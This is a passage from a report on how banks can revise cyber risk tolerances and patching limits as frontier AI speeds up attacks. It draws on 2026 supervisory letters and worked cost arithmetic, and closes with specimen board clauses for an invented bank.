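Near misses at other firms count as well. A bank that learns of the insurer's test can run the same test on its own agents that week. For attacks on payment systems, the bank may have only other firms' experience to learn from. Firms are reluctant to publicize their near misses, and Buch asked the largest euro-area banks to use secure arrangements for sharing information about flaws and threats.

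### The failure of a written assumption

The bank's register of assumptions would hold an entry like this one:

> Attackers need about 25 days to turn a published flaw into a working attack. If our analysts or a supervisor put the figure below 22 days, we must refer the 30-day repair limit to the risk committee within ten working days. Only the chief risk officer may change the 25-day estimate.

At 22 days, each flaw exposes the bank for 8 days instead of the 5 the board accepted. A trigger at 24 days would give earlier warning, but it would also fire when nothing had changed if the analysts' estimate usually moves by a day or two each quarter.

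Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), similarly warned in its April bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that frontier AI "forces us to revisit traditional risk management assumptions". It gave patch management and incident response as examples of practices that might no longer be effective. *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), issued by the body that watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, reported that frontier models could build a working attack in minutes or hours, where human experts used to need days or weeks.

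A failed assumption is easier to act on than a capability result because it is already tied to a particular limit, and staff can put the new figure into the same calculation. After a capability result, the board knows that something has changed but still has to work out what.

The ESRB also described an assumption that few banks had probably written down, that serious flaws turn up slowly enough for engineers to keep pace. Suppose the bank's engineers can test and install 40 critical patches a month, and 30 arrive. If AI tools find flaws faster and 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a month. After two months, the queue holds 40 patches, a full month's work, and every new repair misses the 30-day limit. The bank's monthly report would at least show those delays. But the engineers could also meet the limit by testing patches less carefully, which makes outages more likely. The ESRB warned that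 institutions might face this choice.

The FSB recommends recording the key assumptions behind each AI use case and regularly reassessing internal assumptions to avoid "outdated mental models or blind spots". A record of AI use cases would include the refund agent's 2% error rate but not the 25 days, because that figure concerns criminals' AI and the bank's ordinary software. The register therefore has to list the assumptions behind each limit, including limits that seem unrelated to AI.

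Someone also has to judge whether an assumption has failed. Silicon Valley Bank replaced an assumption about its depositors with a more convenient one and had a study to support it. In the bank's entry, a supervisor's estimate counts as well as the analysts' own, so the analysts can't keep the matter from the committee by standing by theirs.

### A supervisor's demand

> When a supervisor asks firms to review their risk appetite, their tolerances or the controls behind a limit, the company secretary puts the request before the risk committee within ten working days, no matter who at the firm received it.

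On 29 April 2026, Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, emailed banks and insurers about its bulletin. The email went to their chief technology, information security and risk officers, according to *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reuters obtained a partly redacted copy under access-to-information rules. The bulletin suggested giving boards timely information on how faster threats could affect the institution's defences, but the directors depended on those officers to pass it on.

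APRA also wrote to Australian institutions in April. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued their joint statement in May, and a British industry group, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, followed in June with guidance for firms. On 7 July the ESRB published its warning and Buch sent her letter on behalf of the European Central Bank (ECB).

| Date in 2026 | From | Mainly to | On tolerances and limits |
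|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | OSFI | Technology, security and risk chiefs | Consider whether key controls still work at a sufficient pace |
| April | APRA | All the institutions it regulates | Keep AI strategy consistent with risk appetite and tolerance, and define triggers |
| May | FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | Regulated firms | No specific request; boards should understand the risk, and spending should reflect it |
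| 7 July | ESRB | Financial authorities | No specific request; authorities should ensure that boards are committed to reducing the risk |
| 7 July | Buch, for the ECB | Chief executives of large banks | Review metrics and tolerance thresholds, for the bank's own use of AI and for indirect exposure |

OSFI's email came 22 days after Anthropic's announcement, which is quick for a public authority, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 six days before the email. The ECB's letter, the only one of the five to ask explicitly for a review of tolerance thresholds, came 91 days after the announcement. Banks had until 31 October, 207 days after the announcement, to submit their plans. If AI's cyber capabilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February, they grew by a factor of about 2.7 in those 207 days.

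The American authorities acted much faster, calling in bank chiefs on the day of the announcement. But that meeting was for the largest banks, so a small lender would have learned of it from the news.

A supervisor's guidance has to suit every institution it supervises, so it will probably always come later than a bank's check of its own figures. Supervisors also differ in how firmly they ask. Buch wrote in the main text of her letter that banks' risk tolerance frameworks "may need to be revisited", while the annex says that risk appetite frameworks "should be reviewed". The annex ends by suggesting more gently that banks could consider whether their wider frameworks still suit the risks they face, including their policies for making new loans, presumably because a borrower badly damaged by an attack may not repay. The British statement was explicitly not intended to introduce new expectations,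 though British firms already had impact tolerances under existing rules.

The great strength of a supervisor's demand is that managers can't waive it. The ECB's also set a deadline and named a recipient for the plan. To allow time for the work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. The letter was a useful backstop for a board that had done nothing since April, but a board that relied on it as its only trigger would have left its 30-day repair limit unchanged for three months.

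### What banks did next

The letters are much better evidence of what supervisors asked for than of what banks changed. APRA had heard "clear recognition" from institutions that their cyber defences needed a step change, but a bank can recognize that without changing any of its limits. The ECB's supervisory teams will discuss each bank's plan with the bank and monitor progress. The ECB will also compare the plans, which should show how many banks proposed new tolerance thresholds, and share its conclusions with the banks. Finding out whether the thresholds constrained any bank would require comparing the limits in force on 6 April with those in force a year later, and looking at what each bank gave up to stay within the new ones.

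APRA's review in late 2025, before the announcement, found that boards were strongly interested in AI's benefits, but many were still developing the technical knowledge they needed to challenge managers about its risks. Few institutions monitored their AI continuously enough to notice promptly when a model drifted or a control failed. If a board requires a review whenever the error rate passes 5%, but the rate is measured only at annual checks, a breach between checks won't trigger a review. APRA didn't report how many boards had defined triggers, and it looked only at large institutions. Smaller ones may well be further behind.

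APRA now expects boards to have "clearly defined triggers" that prompt timely action when AI is not operating as expected. Such triggers suit the refund agent well. But on 7 April the danger to the invented bank came from a model it didn't have. Its own AI was working as expected, so a board that followed only APRA's wording would have had no reason to meet.

### The FSB's sound practices

The FSB's 12 voluntary practices from 2026 have a similar emphasis. Orrick (2026) reported that the FSB had not developed the June version to address frontier model risks, though some of the practices would help institutions respond to them.

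The first practice concerns the board. According to DIGIT's summary of the final version, institutions should keep their use of AI in line with their strategy and risk appetite, with appropriate oversight from senior leadership. The fourth practice, on adaptability, is to continuously review and update governance, capabilities and risk management as AI evolves. The FSB revised the June draft to say more about AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers.

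Under the June draft, a board would consider AI when setting risk appetite and tolerance, and might list prohibited uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. It would also regularly reassess the institution's approach to AI, including earlier decisions not to use it. A jump in capability can make an old prohibition too strict as well as an old permission too generous, so the board should review both when a trigger occurs.

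The FSB also defined risk tolerance, which its 2013 principles had not done, as the boundaries of specific risks that an institution "can take or withstand". "Boundaries" fits how most boards use the term. "Withstand" is less helpful because it describes the institution's capacity.

As in 2013, the draft doesn't say how often "regularly" is, and "continuously" is no easier to check. An institution could adopt the practice on adaptability in good faith and still have no date or event that obliges its board to meet. The final report also came out only 16 days before the ECB's deadline, when euro-area banks had probably written most of their plans. Bailey (2026) cautioned ministers about frontier AI in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* on 31 August, when those banks had already used almost half the time they had.

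### What false alarms cost

A board could avoid missing a change in AI capabilities by reviewing its risk tolerance after every important model release. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a missed change would do.

Suppose developers release twelve notable models in a year, and two of them matter to the bank. If one review costs *c*, reviewing all twelve costs 12*c*. A narrower trigger prompts only two reviews, one of a model that matters and one of a model that doesn't. The bank misses the other model that matters and loses *L* as a result, so the narrower trigger costs 2*c* + *L*. Reviewing every model is cheaper whenever *L* is more than 10*c*.

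The bank assumed earlier that each review costs £20,000, so 10*c* is £200,000. The refund fraud cost the bank an extra £8,000 a day, so a missed change like that would have to run for 25 days to justify reviewing everything. With monthly checks, the bank would find it after about 15 days on average, at a cost of £120,000. The narrow trigger is therefore probably the better choice for refunds.

For the payment system, however, if missing a new capability raises the chance of a £50 million outage by one percentage point, it adds £500,000 to the expected loss, and the bank should review every release. A bank can reasonably use broad triggers for rare disasters and narrow ones for small, frequent losses that it would soon notice anyway.

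This calculation assumes that directors recognize every important model they review. Directors who sit through ten pointless reviews a year may stop paying attention. Suppose they then recognize only half of the models that matter, while directors who meet twice a year recognize nine in ten. Reviewing everything then costs 12*c* plus one missed change on average, and the narrow trigger costs 2*c* plus 1.1 missed changes (the one that never reaches the board, and a tenth of the other). Reviewing everything is cheaper only if *L* is above 100*c*, or £2 million, which is ten times the earlier break-even point.

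The bank can avoid most of this by having an analyst look at each release first.

| Policy | Board reviews | Changes missed | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every release | 12 | 0 | £240,000 |
| Narrow trigger | 2 | 1 | £40,000 + *L* |
| Analyst screens, board reviews the doubtful ones | 4 | 0 | £86,000 |

The analyst spends a day, at a cost of £500, on each of the twelve releases and sends four to the board. This screening is cheaper than the narrow trigger if a missed change would cost more than £46,000, which is less than six days of losses from the refund fraud. It depends on the analyst recognizing both models that matter, so the analyst should work from the register of assumptions and report to the chief risk officer, not to a business that wants higher limits.

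The analyst's time is a larger burden for a small lender, because reading about a new model takes a day whatever the size of the bank. The ESRB pointed to fixed costs like this as one reason some institutions are less able to cope with frontier AI, and warned that the weakest institution may affect the stability of the whole system. Fifty small lenders could share one analyst, which would cut each lender's screening cost from £6,000 a year to £120. Each lender would still have to compare the analyst's findings with its own limits.

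A board cannot predict from these figures which two models will matter. It can improve its guesses by recording each release, what the analyst decided, and whether the model affected the bank. After two or three years the record would show whether the screen was too loose or too tight, although AI may have changed so much by then that the early entries are of little use.

### Triggers and the annual review

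A bank that relies on an annual review alone will respond to a change that comes at a random time six months late on average. Suppose the invented bank has ten critical flaws a month, and faster attackers add 24 days of exposure to each. Over six months, this adds 1,440 days of exposure across 60 flaws. If the bank responds within two weeks, the added exposure is about 120 days.

However, a serious argument against relying on triggers is that if AI capability rises a little every week, a board that waits for an event may never revise its risk tolerance. OSFI wrote that frontier AI "is not a discrete or time-limited event", and Buch called the change in cyber threats a long-term shift that banks should not tie to any single tool.

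A board can turn a steady rise into an event by choosing a level in advance, as the bank did with its 22 days, but only for things that somebody thought to measure. Suppose a clerk who checks the agent's refunds catches 90% of the errors in January, and one percentage point fewer each month as the work becomes routine. By December the clerk misses 21% of the errors, up from 10%, though no month looked very different from the one before. If nobody had set a level for the clerk's performance, no trigger would fire, and only a scheduled review would find the problem.

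The ESRB will reassess frontier AI in its risk assessment every quarter. A bank could also review quarterly the few limits that depend most on what attackers can do, and keep the annual review for the rest. APRA would probably want more than quarterly reviews for AI systems themselves. It found institutions relying on checks made at a single point in time, which it thought poorly suited to models that learn, adapt and degrade.

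Once triggers are in place, the board also uses its annual review to check them. It can ask which triggers fired, what the resulting reviews changed, and which important events did not prompt a review. If no trigger fired in a year like 2026, that would suggest the board had set them badly. The company secretary could also run a yearly drill by sending the head of security an invented test result without warning and counting the days until the risk committee meets.

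## How to restate the tolerance: tighten, keep or loosen

A trigger requires the risk committee to meet, but the committee still has to choose a new figure or keep the old one. To do that, it needs to know how much the risk has grown. The invented bank's 30-day limit for repairing serious software flaws is a good example because the arithmetic is short and several authorities gave advice on such limits in 2026.

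### What a 30-day limit allows

So far the bank has counted the days on which a flaw was open and attackers had a working attack. Its board would learn more from the chance that somebody attacks the bank through the flaw before engineers install the repair, or *patch*. In a simple model, the daily chance of attack stays constant while the flaw is open, so the delay before an attack has an exponential distribution. If the average delay is *m* days, the chance of an attack before a patch on day *d* is 1 − exp(−*d*/*m*).

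When attacks take 300 days on average, a patch on day 30 comes too late 9.5% of the time. If stronger AI cuts the average to 30 days, the patch comes too late 63% of the time, even though the bank never breaches its limit.

| Average delay before an attack | Chance of attack before a day-30 patch | Limit that keeps the chance at 9.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 9.5% | 30 days |
| 100 days | 26% | 10 days |
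| 30 days | 63% | 3 days |
| 10 days | 95% | 1 day |

Most attackers who get in through one flaw achieve little. In this hypothetical example, the bank has 120 serious flaws a year, and one successful attack in 1,000 stops customers' payments for more than four hours and costs £50 million. The board tolerates a 1.5% yearly chance of such an outage. The chance is about 1.1% when attackers take an average of 300 days to exploit a flaw, but about 7.3% when they take 30 days, which is nearly five times the tolerance.

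This simplified model assumes that engineers patch every flaw on the last permitted day. If they patched evenly over the 30 days, attackers would get in first about 5% of the time before the change and 37% after it. The model also treats each flaw separately, but firms told the FCA that frontier AI models can combine several lower-rated flaws into one route into a system. A limit that applies only to serious flaws doesn't cover these lower-rated ones.

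The model also allows attacks from the first day, although the bank originally assumed that attackers needed 25 days to build one. If nobody can attack for 25 days, and attackers then take another 50 days on average to reach this bank, a patch on day 30 again comes too late 9.5% of the time. If the 25 days shrink to one, the figure rises to 44%. A limit of six days brings it back to 9.5%. Reasonable analysts could therefore recommend a limit of three days or six from much the same evidence.

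Many attacks come before there is any patch to install, so even a limit of zero days is too late to prevent them. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw has dropped to −7 days, counting from the patch's release. It was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, so most of the fall came before Claude Mythos Preview existed. This average can cover only flaws that were exploited, so it is not an estimate of *m*, which must also reflect the many flaws that nobody exploits.

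A tenfold fall in *m* is a harsh assumption. Rapid7, a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. If the number of disclosed flaws had stayed the same, that increase would roughly halve *m*, from 300 to 150, and raise the 9.5% to 18%. But a board that tested its limit only against last year's change would be relying on recent history, much as UBS did.

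### The board's choices

Cutting the limit to three days is a recalibration, since the 1.5% tolerance stays the same. The new limit is also close to industry advice at the time. In June 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a British industry group, said that repair times may need to shrink from weeks to days and in some cases hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats, also recommended repairs within hours or days in its *Updated Sector Risk Advisory*.

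The American government has already tightened its tolerance for security flaws in its own computers. On 10 June the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave civilian agencies as little as three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws. Automox, which sells patching software, reports that the old deadlines were 15 days for flaws reachable from the internet and about two weeks for those on CISA's list of flaws already in use by attackers. CISA said it made the change because attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time. According to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*, the agency sets deadlines by whether the system faces the public internet, whether the flaw is on that list, whether an attack can run automatically, and how much control an attacker would gain.

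Three days leaves little time for testing. After its meeting in June, FSB (2026) called patching important but warned that it "may add to problems if rushed or poorly executed". The invented bank can put rough figures on this. A failed patch interrupts service for an hour and costs £100,000, and a successful attack costs £50,000 on average (£50 million one time in 1,000). With attacks taking 30 days on average, the costs might look like this:

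| Limit | Attack comes before the patch | Patch fails | Expected cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | 1% | £32,600 |
| 10 days | 28% | 5% | £19,200 |
| 3 days | 9.5% | 10% | £14,800 |
| 1 day | 3.3% | 25% | £26,600 |

A one-day patching deadline costs the bank more than a ten-day one, even though it nearly eliminates attacks. The best deadline depends heavily on the patch failure rates, which are invented, so a bank should find out how often its own hurried patches fail before copying another organization's deadline.

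Even the three-day limit means more interruptions to service. With 120 flaws a year, the bank goes from about one failed patch a year to twelve, or twelve hours of interrupted service. If its board tolerates only six hours a year of interruptions from patching, the bank can't stay within both tolerances. AFME, the trade association for European wholesale markets, wrote in *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter to the European Central Bank, that firms may need to adjust risk parameters, including downtime, to patch, and asked supervisors to allow it. CMORG also tells firms to update their risk appetite frameworks to cover trade-offs between resilience and service availability, as reported in Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026). So the bank needs to restate its tolerance for downtime when it recalibrates its repair limit.

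The bank could instead expose fewer systems to attackers. *Tightened Deadlines* reports that CISA's directive lets agencies repair a system, disable it or take it out of service within the three days. Disconnecting a system gives engineers time to test the patch properly, which suits systems that customers can do without for a while but suits the payment system badly. The bank also could not easily keep its 30-day limit by permanently running fewer internet-facing systems, because it would have to cut its exposed flaws from 120 a year to 18 to bring the yearly chance of a serious outage back to 1.1%.

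Other defences can make a successful attack less harmful. When a firm can't patch immediately, OSFI recommends access restrictions and segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. To offset the whole increase in risk, these barriers would have to stop 85% of the attacks that now reach the payment system if the limit is 30 days, but only two-thirds if it is ten days. With a ten-day limit and these barriers, the expected cost per flaw falls to about £9,800, so the combination is better than a three-day limit if the barriers cost less than £600,000 a year.

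Advisers disagree about how far to trust such barriers. FS-ISAC's first advisory, *Sector Risk Advisory*, told firms to end long-standing exceptions where a patch exists and not to assume that other controls are enough. Luxembourg's financial supervisor urged firms to strengthen response and recovery instead of relying mainly on faster patching, according to GRC Report's *AI Is Collapsing the Time Between Vulnerability & Attack, Luxembourg Regulator Warns*. Both are probably right about different flaws. An untested barrier doesn't justify leaving a known flaw unpatched for a year, but when attackers strike before a patch exists, the bank can rely only on barriers and recovery.

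Finally, the board could keep the 30 days and accept a 7.3% yearly chance of a serious outage. The risk is the same as if nobody had reviewed the limit, but the directors have knowingly accepted it. One £50 million outage would exceed the bank's £30 million appetite for operational losses, so the board would have to restate the appetite too. It could not accept outages that exceed the bank's capacity, either by losing more than £300 million or by breaching its legal obligations. For a small lender waiting six months for a supplier to replace an old system, accepting the risk until a fixed date may be the honest choice.

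A board may also want a stricter tolerance than before. It accepted a 1.5% chance of an outage when other banks would still be working, but that chance may be too high when the same tools can stop those banks too.

### Carrying out a revision

At the invented bank, a revision might run as follows, counting working days from the trigger.

| Step | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Interim limit | Chief risk officer | Day 2 |
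| Fresh estimate of the risk profile | Security and risk staff | Day 6 |
| Independent challenge | Somebody with no stake in the answer | Day 8 |
| Decision | Risk committee, or the board if a tolerance changes | Day 10 |
| New limits in force | Chief risk officer and system owners | Day 15 |
| Expiry | Risk committee | Three months after the decision |

The chief risk officer sets the interim limit before the estimate is ready because attackers won't wait for the estimate. If the old limit stayed in force for the two weeks until the committee met, a flaw left open that whole time would have a 37% chance of being attacked. The interim limit can be a rough figure, such as three days to patch or disconnect, as long as engineers can meet it.

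The bank can use its own records for the fresh estimate. It has about ten serious flaws a month. Suppose it patches them evenly over 30 days. Attackers would then get in through three or more unpatched flaws in about 1% of months if attacks still took 300 days on average, but in 78% of months if the average had fallen to 30 days. One month's records may therefore be enough to distinguish the two averages, provided the bank notices the attacks. Four days of records are not enough, so the first estimate will have to rely on published tests and on what other banks report.

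A challenger adds more by building a rival estimate than by only checking the arithmetic. They might include the attackers' head start, for example, and tell the committee that six days would be enough instead of three. The FCA suggested that firms may need to distinguish between observed risks, evidence specific to the firm, and more speculative scenarios. A committee could ask for every input to be labelled as one of these. In this example, the number of flaws is an observation from the bank's own records, but the tenfold fall in *m* is speculation until the month's records arrive.

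An organization may tighten some figures while keeping or loosening others. In this case, the committee could cut the repair limit from 30 days to three. It could also ask the board to keep the 1.5% tolerance for serious outages and to raise the tolerance for patching interruptions from six hours a year to fifteen.

New limits often fail because other parts of the bank can't keep up. In its review, the FCA asks firms where bottlenecks are likely in checking findings, testing patches and changing live systems. If a change board meets on Thursdays, the bank can't meet a three-day limit for a patch released on Friday, however fast its engineers are. CMORG advises firms to agree emergency routes in advance, which here could mean letting two named managers approve a patch by telephone.

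The expiry date depends on how fast the threat is growing. The estimates here make the large assumption that *m* halves every 4.7 months, which is the AI Security Institute's doubling time for cyber capabilities. The new three-day limit would then come too late for 14% of flaws after three months and 44% after a year. The bank would exceed its 1.5% tolerance after about two months, so even a quarterly expiry date needs triggers to cover the last month.

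When the tighter limit reaches its expiry date, it is safer to keep it in force until the committee decides than to let the old 30-day limit return automatically. Otherwise, a manager who disliked the tighter limit could end it just by delaying the meeting.

### Waiting periods

AI developers have begun to use a *waiting period* as a default, which means they don't put a new model to some particular use for a set time after it is ready. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

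Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has adopted 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) described the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of commercial pressure, though Amodei said the period may grow. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

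Forecasters disagree with that verdict a little. Lifland called the 14-day wait non-negligible and predicted that, if it continued throughout AI's takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

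A waiting period can be useful even if it hardly slows anything, because somebody can check the new model in the meantime. Fourteen days looks short for that. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in October. At that pace, a two-week wait would end long before an outsider had challenged the company's conclusions, though 60 days might just be enough. METR now has staff with employee-like access at Anthropic, which should make reviews faster.

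The 14-day wait also ends on a set date, whatever anyone has found by then. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will extend its separate delay to training its next model if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic judges its own progress, but an unresolved problem can at least prolong this delay.

A bank can apply the same idea to its own systems. When the supplier releases a new version of the model behind the bank's refund agent, the bank keeps the old version for 14 days and tests the new one on archived claims. It switches only if the new version passes, and stays with the old one if the tests aren't finished.

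Waiting is a dangerous default for software flaws because attackers can exploit them while the committee decides. If the committee leaves the old limit in place during that time, it has in effect accepted the higher risk. During a review, the bank should therefore default to whichever option risks less, which means leaving the refund agent as it is and repairing software flaws immediately.

Anthropic's wait applies only to research aimed at improving future models' capabilities, so the company can use a new model for security work on the first day. A bank could limit its wait in the same way. It might wait before letting a new model pay refunds, but use it immediately to search an isolated copy of the bank's own code for flaws.

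### Whether loosening should be harder than tightening

Better AI can make a looser limit safe. If AI monitoring caught intruders so quickly that only one successful attack in 6,000 stopped payments, the bank could go back to 30 days and have a 1.3% yearly chance of a serious outage, even with attackers at their new speed. Keeping the tighter limit would then cause eleven unnecessary failed patches a year.

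Old restrictions can also keep a bank from defending itself. OSFI warned that institutions that don't use AI for defence could face a "widening capability gap". GFMA (2026) noted that South Korea's Financial Services Commission eased its rules on separating internal systems from the internet so that 49 large institutions could use AI security tools to test for flaws. Under the joint statement in May, firms in Britain should consider AI-enabled defences that can match the speed of AI-driven attacks. Baker McKenzie (2026) found it unclear whether this applied to every firm and recommended that firms record their reasons for using such tools or not. A board would be sensible to do the same when it keeps an old ban, since that is also a decision about risk.

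The main argument against loosening is that the requests come disproportionately from people who stand to gain, because people rarely ask for a higher limit that they don't want to use. The requests also tend to come once the existing limit has become a constraint. Lehman raised its risk limit three times in a year as it outgrew the limit, and Anthropic relaxed some of its safety rules after breaking them. If the new limit is too loose, it may take years to find out. At a 7.3% yearly chance of a serious outage, the bank has a 68% chance of going five years without one, and the manager who argued for the looser limit would seem to have been right.

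One remedy is to let a single officer tighten a limit but require more people to approve loosening it. The FSB's 2013 principles don't make that distinction.

An invented example illustrates the value of a second approver. A bank receives ten requests a year to loosen a limit, and three are justified. An approver grants 90% of the justified requests and 40% of the rest, so one approver allows 2.7 good changes and 2.8 bad ones a year. If a second, equally good approver must also agree and judges independently, those numbers fall to 2.4 and 1.1. The second approval is worthwhile unless blocking a good change does more than six times as much harm as allowing a bad one. If the second approver simply trusts the first, the extra approval only slows the process.

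AFME's request for flexibility shows that this rule can be hard to apply, because it isn't always clear which direction is looser. Cutting the repair limit to three days tightens one boundary but makes another harder to stay within. South Korea relaxed a security rule to improve security. The bank would therefore have to check a change against every harm the board has set a tolerance for, and treat it as loosening if it brings any of them closer to its boundary. By that test, the chief risk officer couldn't impose a permanent three-day limit alone, which is reasonable given the twelve hours of interruptions it would bring.

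When limits are easy to tighten, small cuts can also add up. If the chief risk officer cuts a 30-day limit by a fifth after each of five false alarms, the limit ends up just under ten days even though the threat hasn't changed. Staff who know this will start working around the limit. Requiring the committee to renew every limit by a set date, and to justify tight limits as well as loose ones, should prevent most of this.

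The strongest reason for flexibility is the need to act quickly. Suppose engineers need to stop payments for five hours to install an urgent patch, which is longer than the board normally allows. If they wait seven days for the committee, attackers have a 21% chance of getting in first. But if managers can loosen limits whenever something seems urgent, they will soon treat too many things as urgent. The board can avoid both the delay and the overuse by approving certain exceptions in advance, with conditions that staff can check.

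With those changes, the proposal to make loosening harder looks sound. It suits AI limits particularly well because people usually notice quickly when a limit is too tight, from queues and failed patches, but may not notice for years when it is too loose.

### Specimen clauses

The invented bank's board could write the result in the same layers as its refund rules, starting with tolerances, limits and review triggers.

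> **1. Tolerances.** We accept a chance of at most 1.5% a year that attackers, whatever tools they use, stop customers' payments for more than four hours by using a software flaw that has an available patch. We also accept up to 15 hours a year of interruptions from patching, none longer than two hours.
>
> **2. Limits.** Engineers must repair or disconnect every internet-facing system with a serious flaw within three days of the patch's release. No software may change the payment system without an engineer's approval.
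>
> **3. Assumptions.** We expect 120 serious flaws a year, an average of 30 days before an attack, and one successful attack in 1,000 to stop payments. The chief risk officer keeps the evidence for each figure.
>
> **4. Review triggers.** The risk committee meets within ten working days if:
> - a tester on our list reports that a model on sale or free to download can turn a patch into a working attack for less than $200;
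> - our analysts or a supervisor put the average delay before an attack below 24 days; or
> - attackers get in through three unpatched flaws in a month.
>
> **5. Interim limits.** The chief risk officer may tighten a limit as soon as a trigger is met. The tighter limit stays in force until the committee decides, and nobody may loosen any limit in clause 2 before then.
>
> **6. Challenge.** Someone who did not write the first estimate and gains nothing from a looser limit gives the committee a second estimate.
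>
> **7. Loosening.** The chief risk officer and the committee must both approve a looser limit and name the assumption that has changed. Only the full board may change a tolerance, and it may not set one beyond the bank's capacity.
>
> **8. Exceptions agreed in advance.** If attackers are already using a flaw against other banks, two named managers may together allow one interruption of up to six hours to install the patch. The three-day limit becomes ten days once two tests, three months apart, show that our internal barriers stop two-thirds of attacks on the payment system. It returns to three days if a later test fails.
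>
> **9. Expiry.** The committee renews or changes every limit within three months. If it misses the deadline, any loosening since the last renewal lapses and the other limits stay in force.
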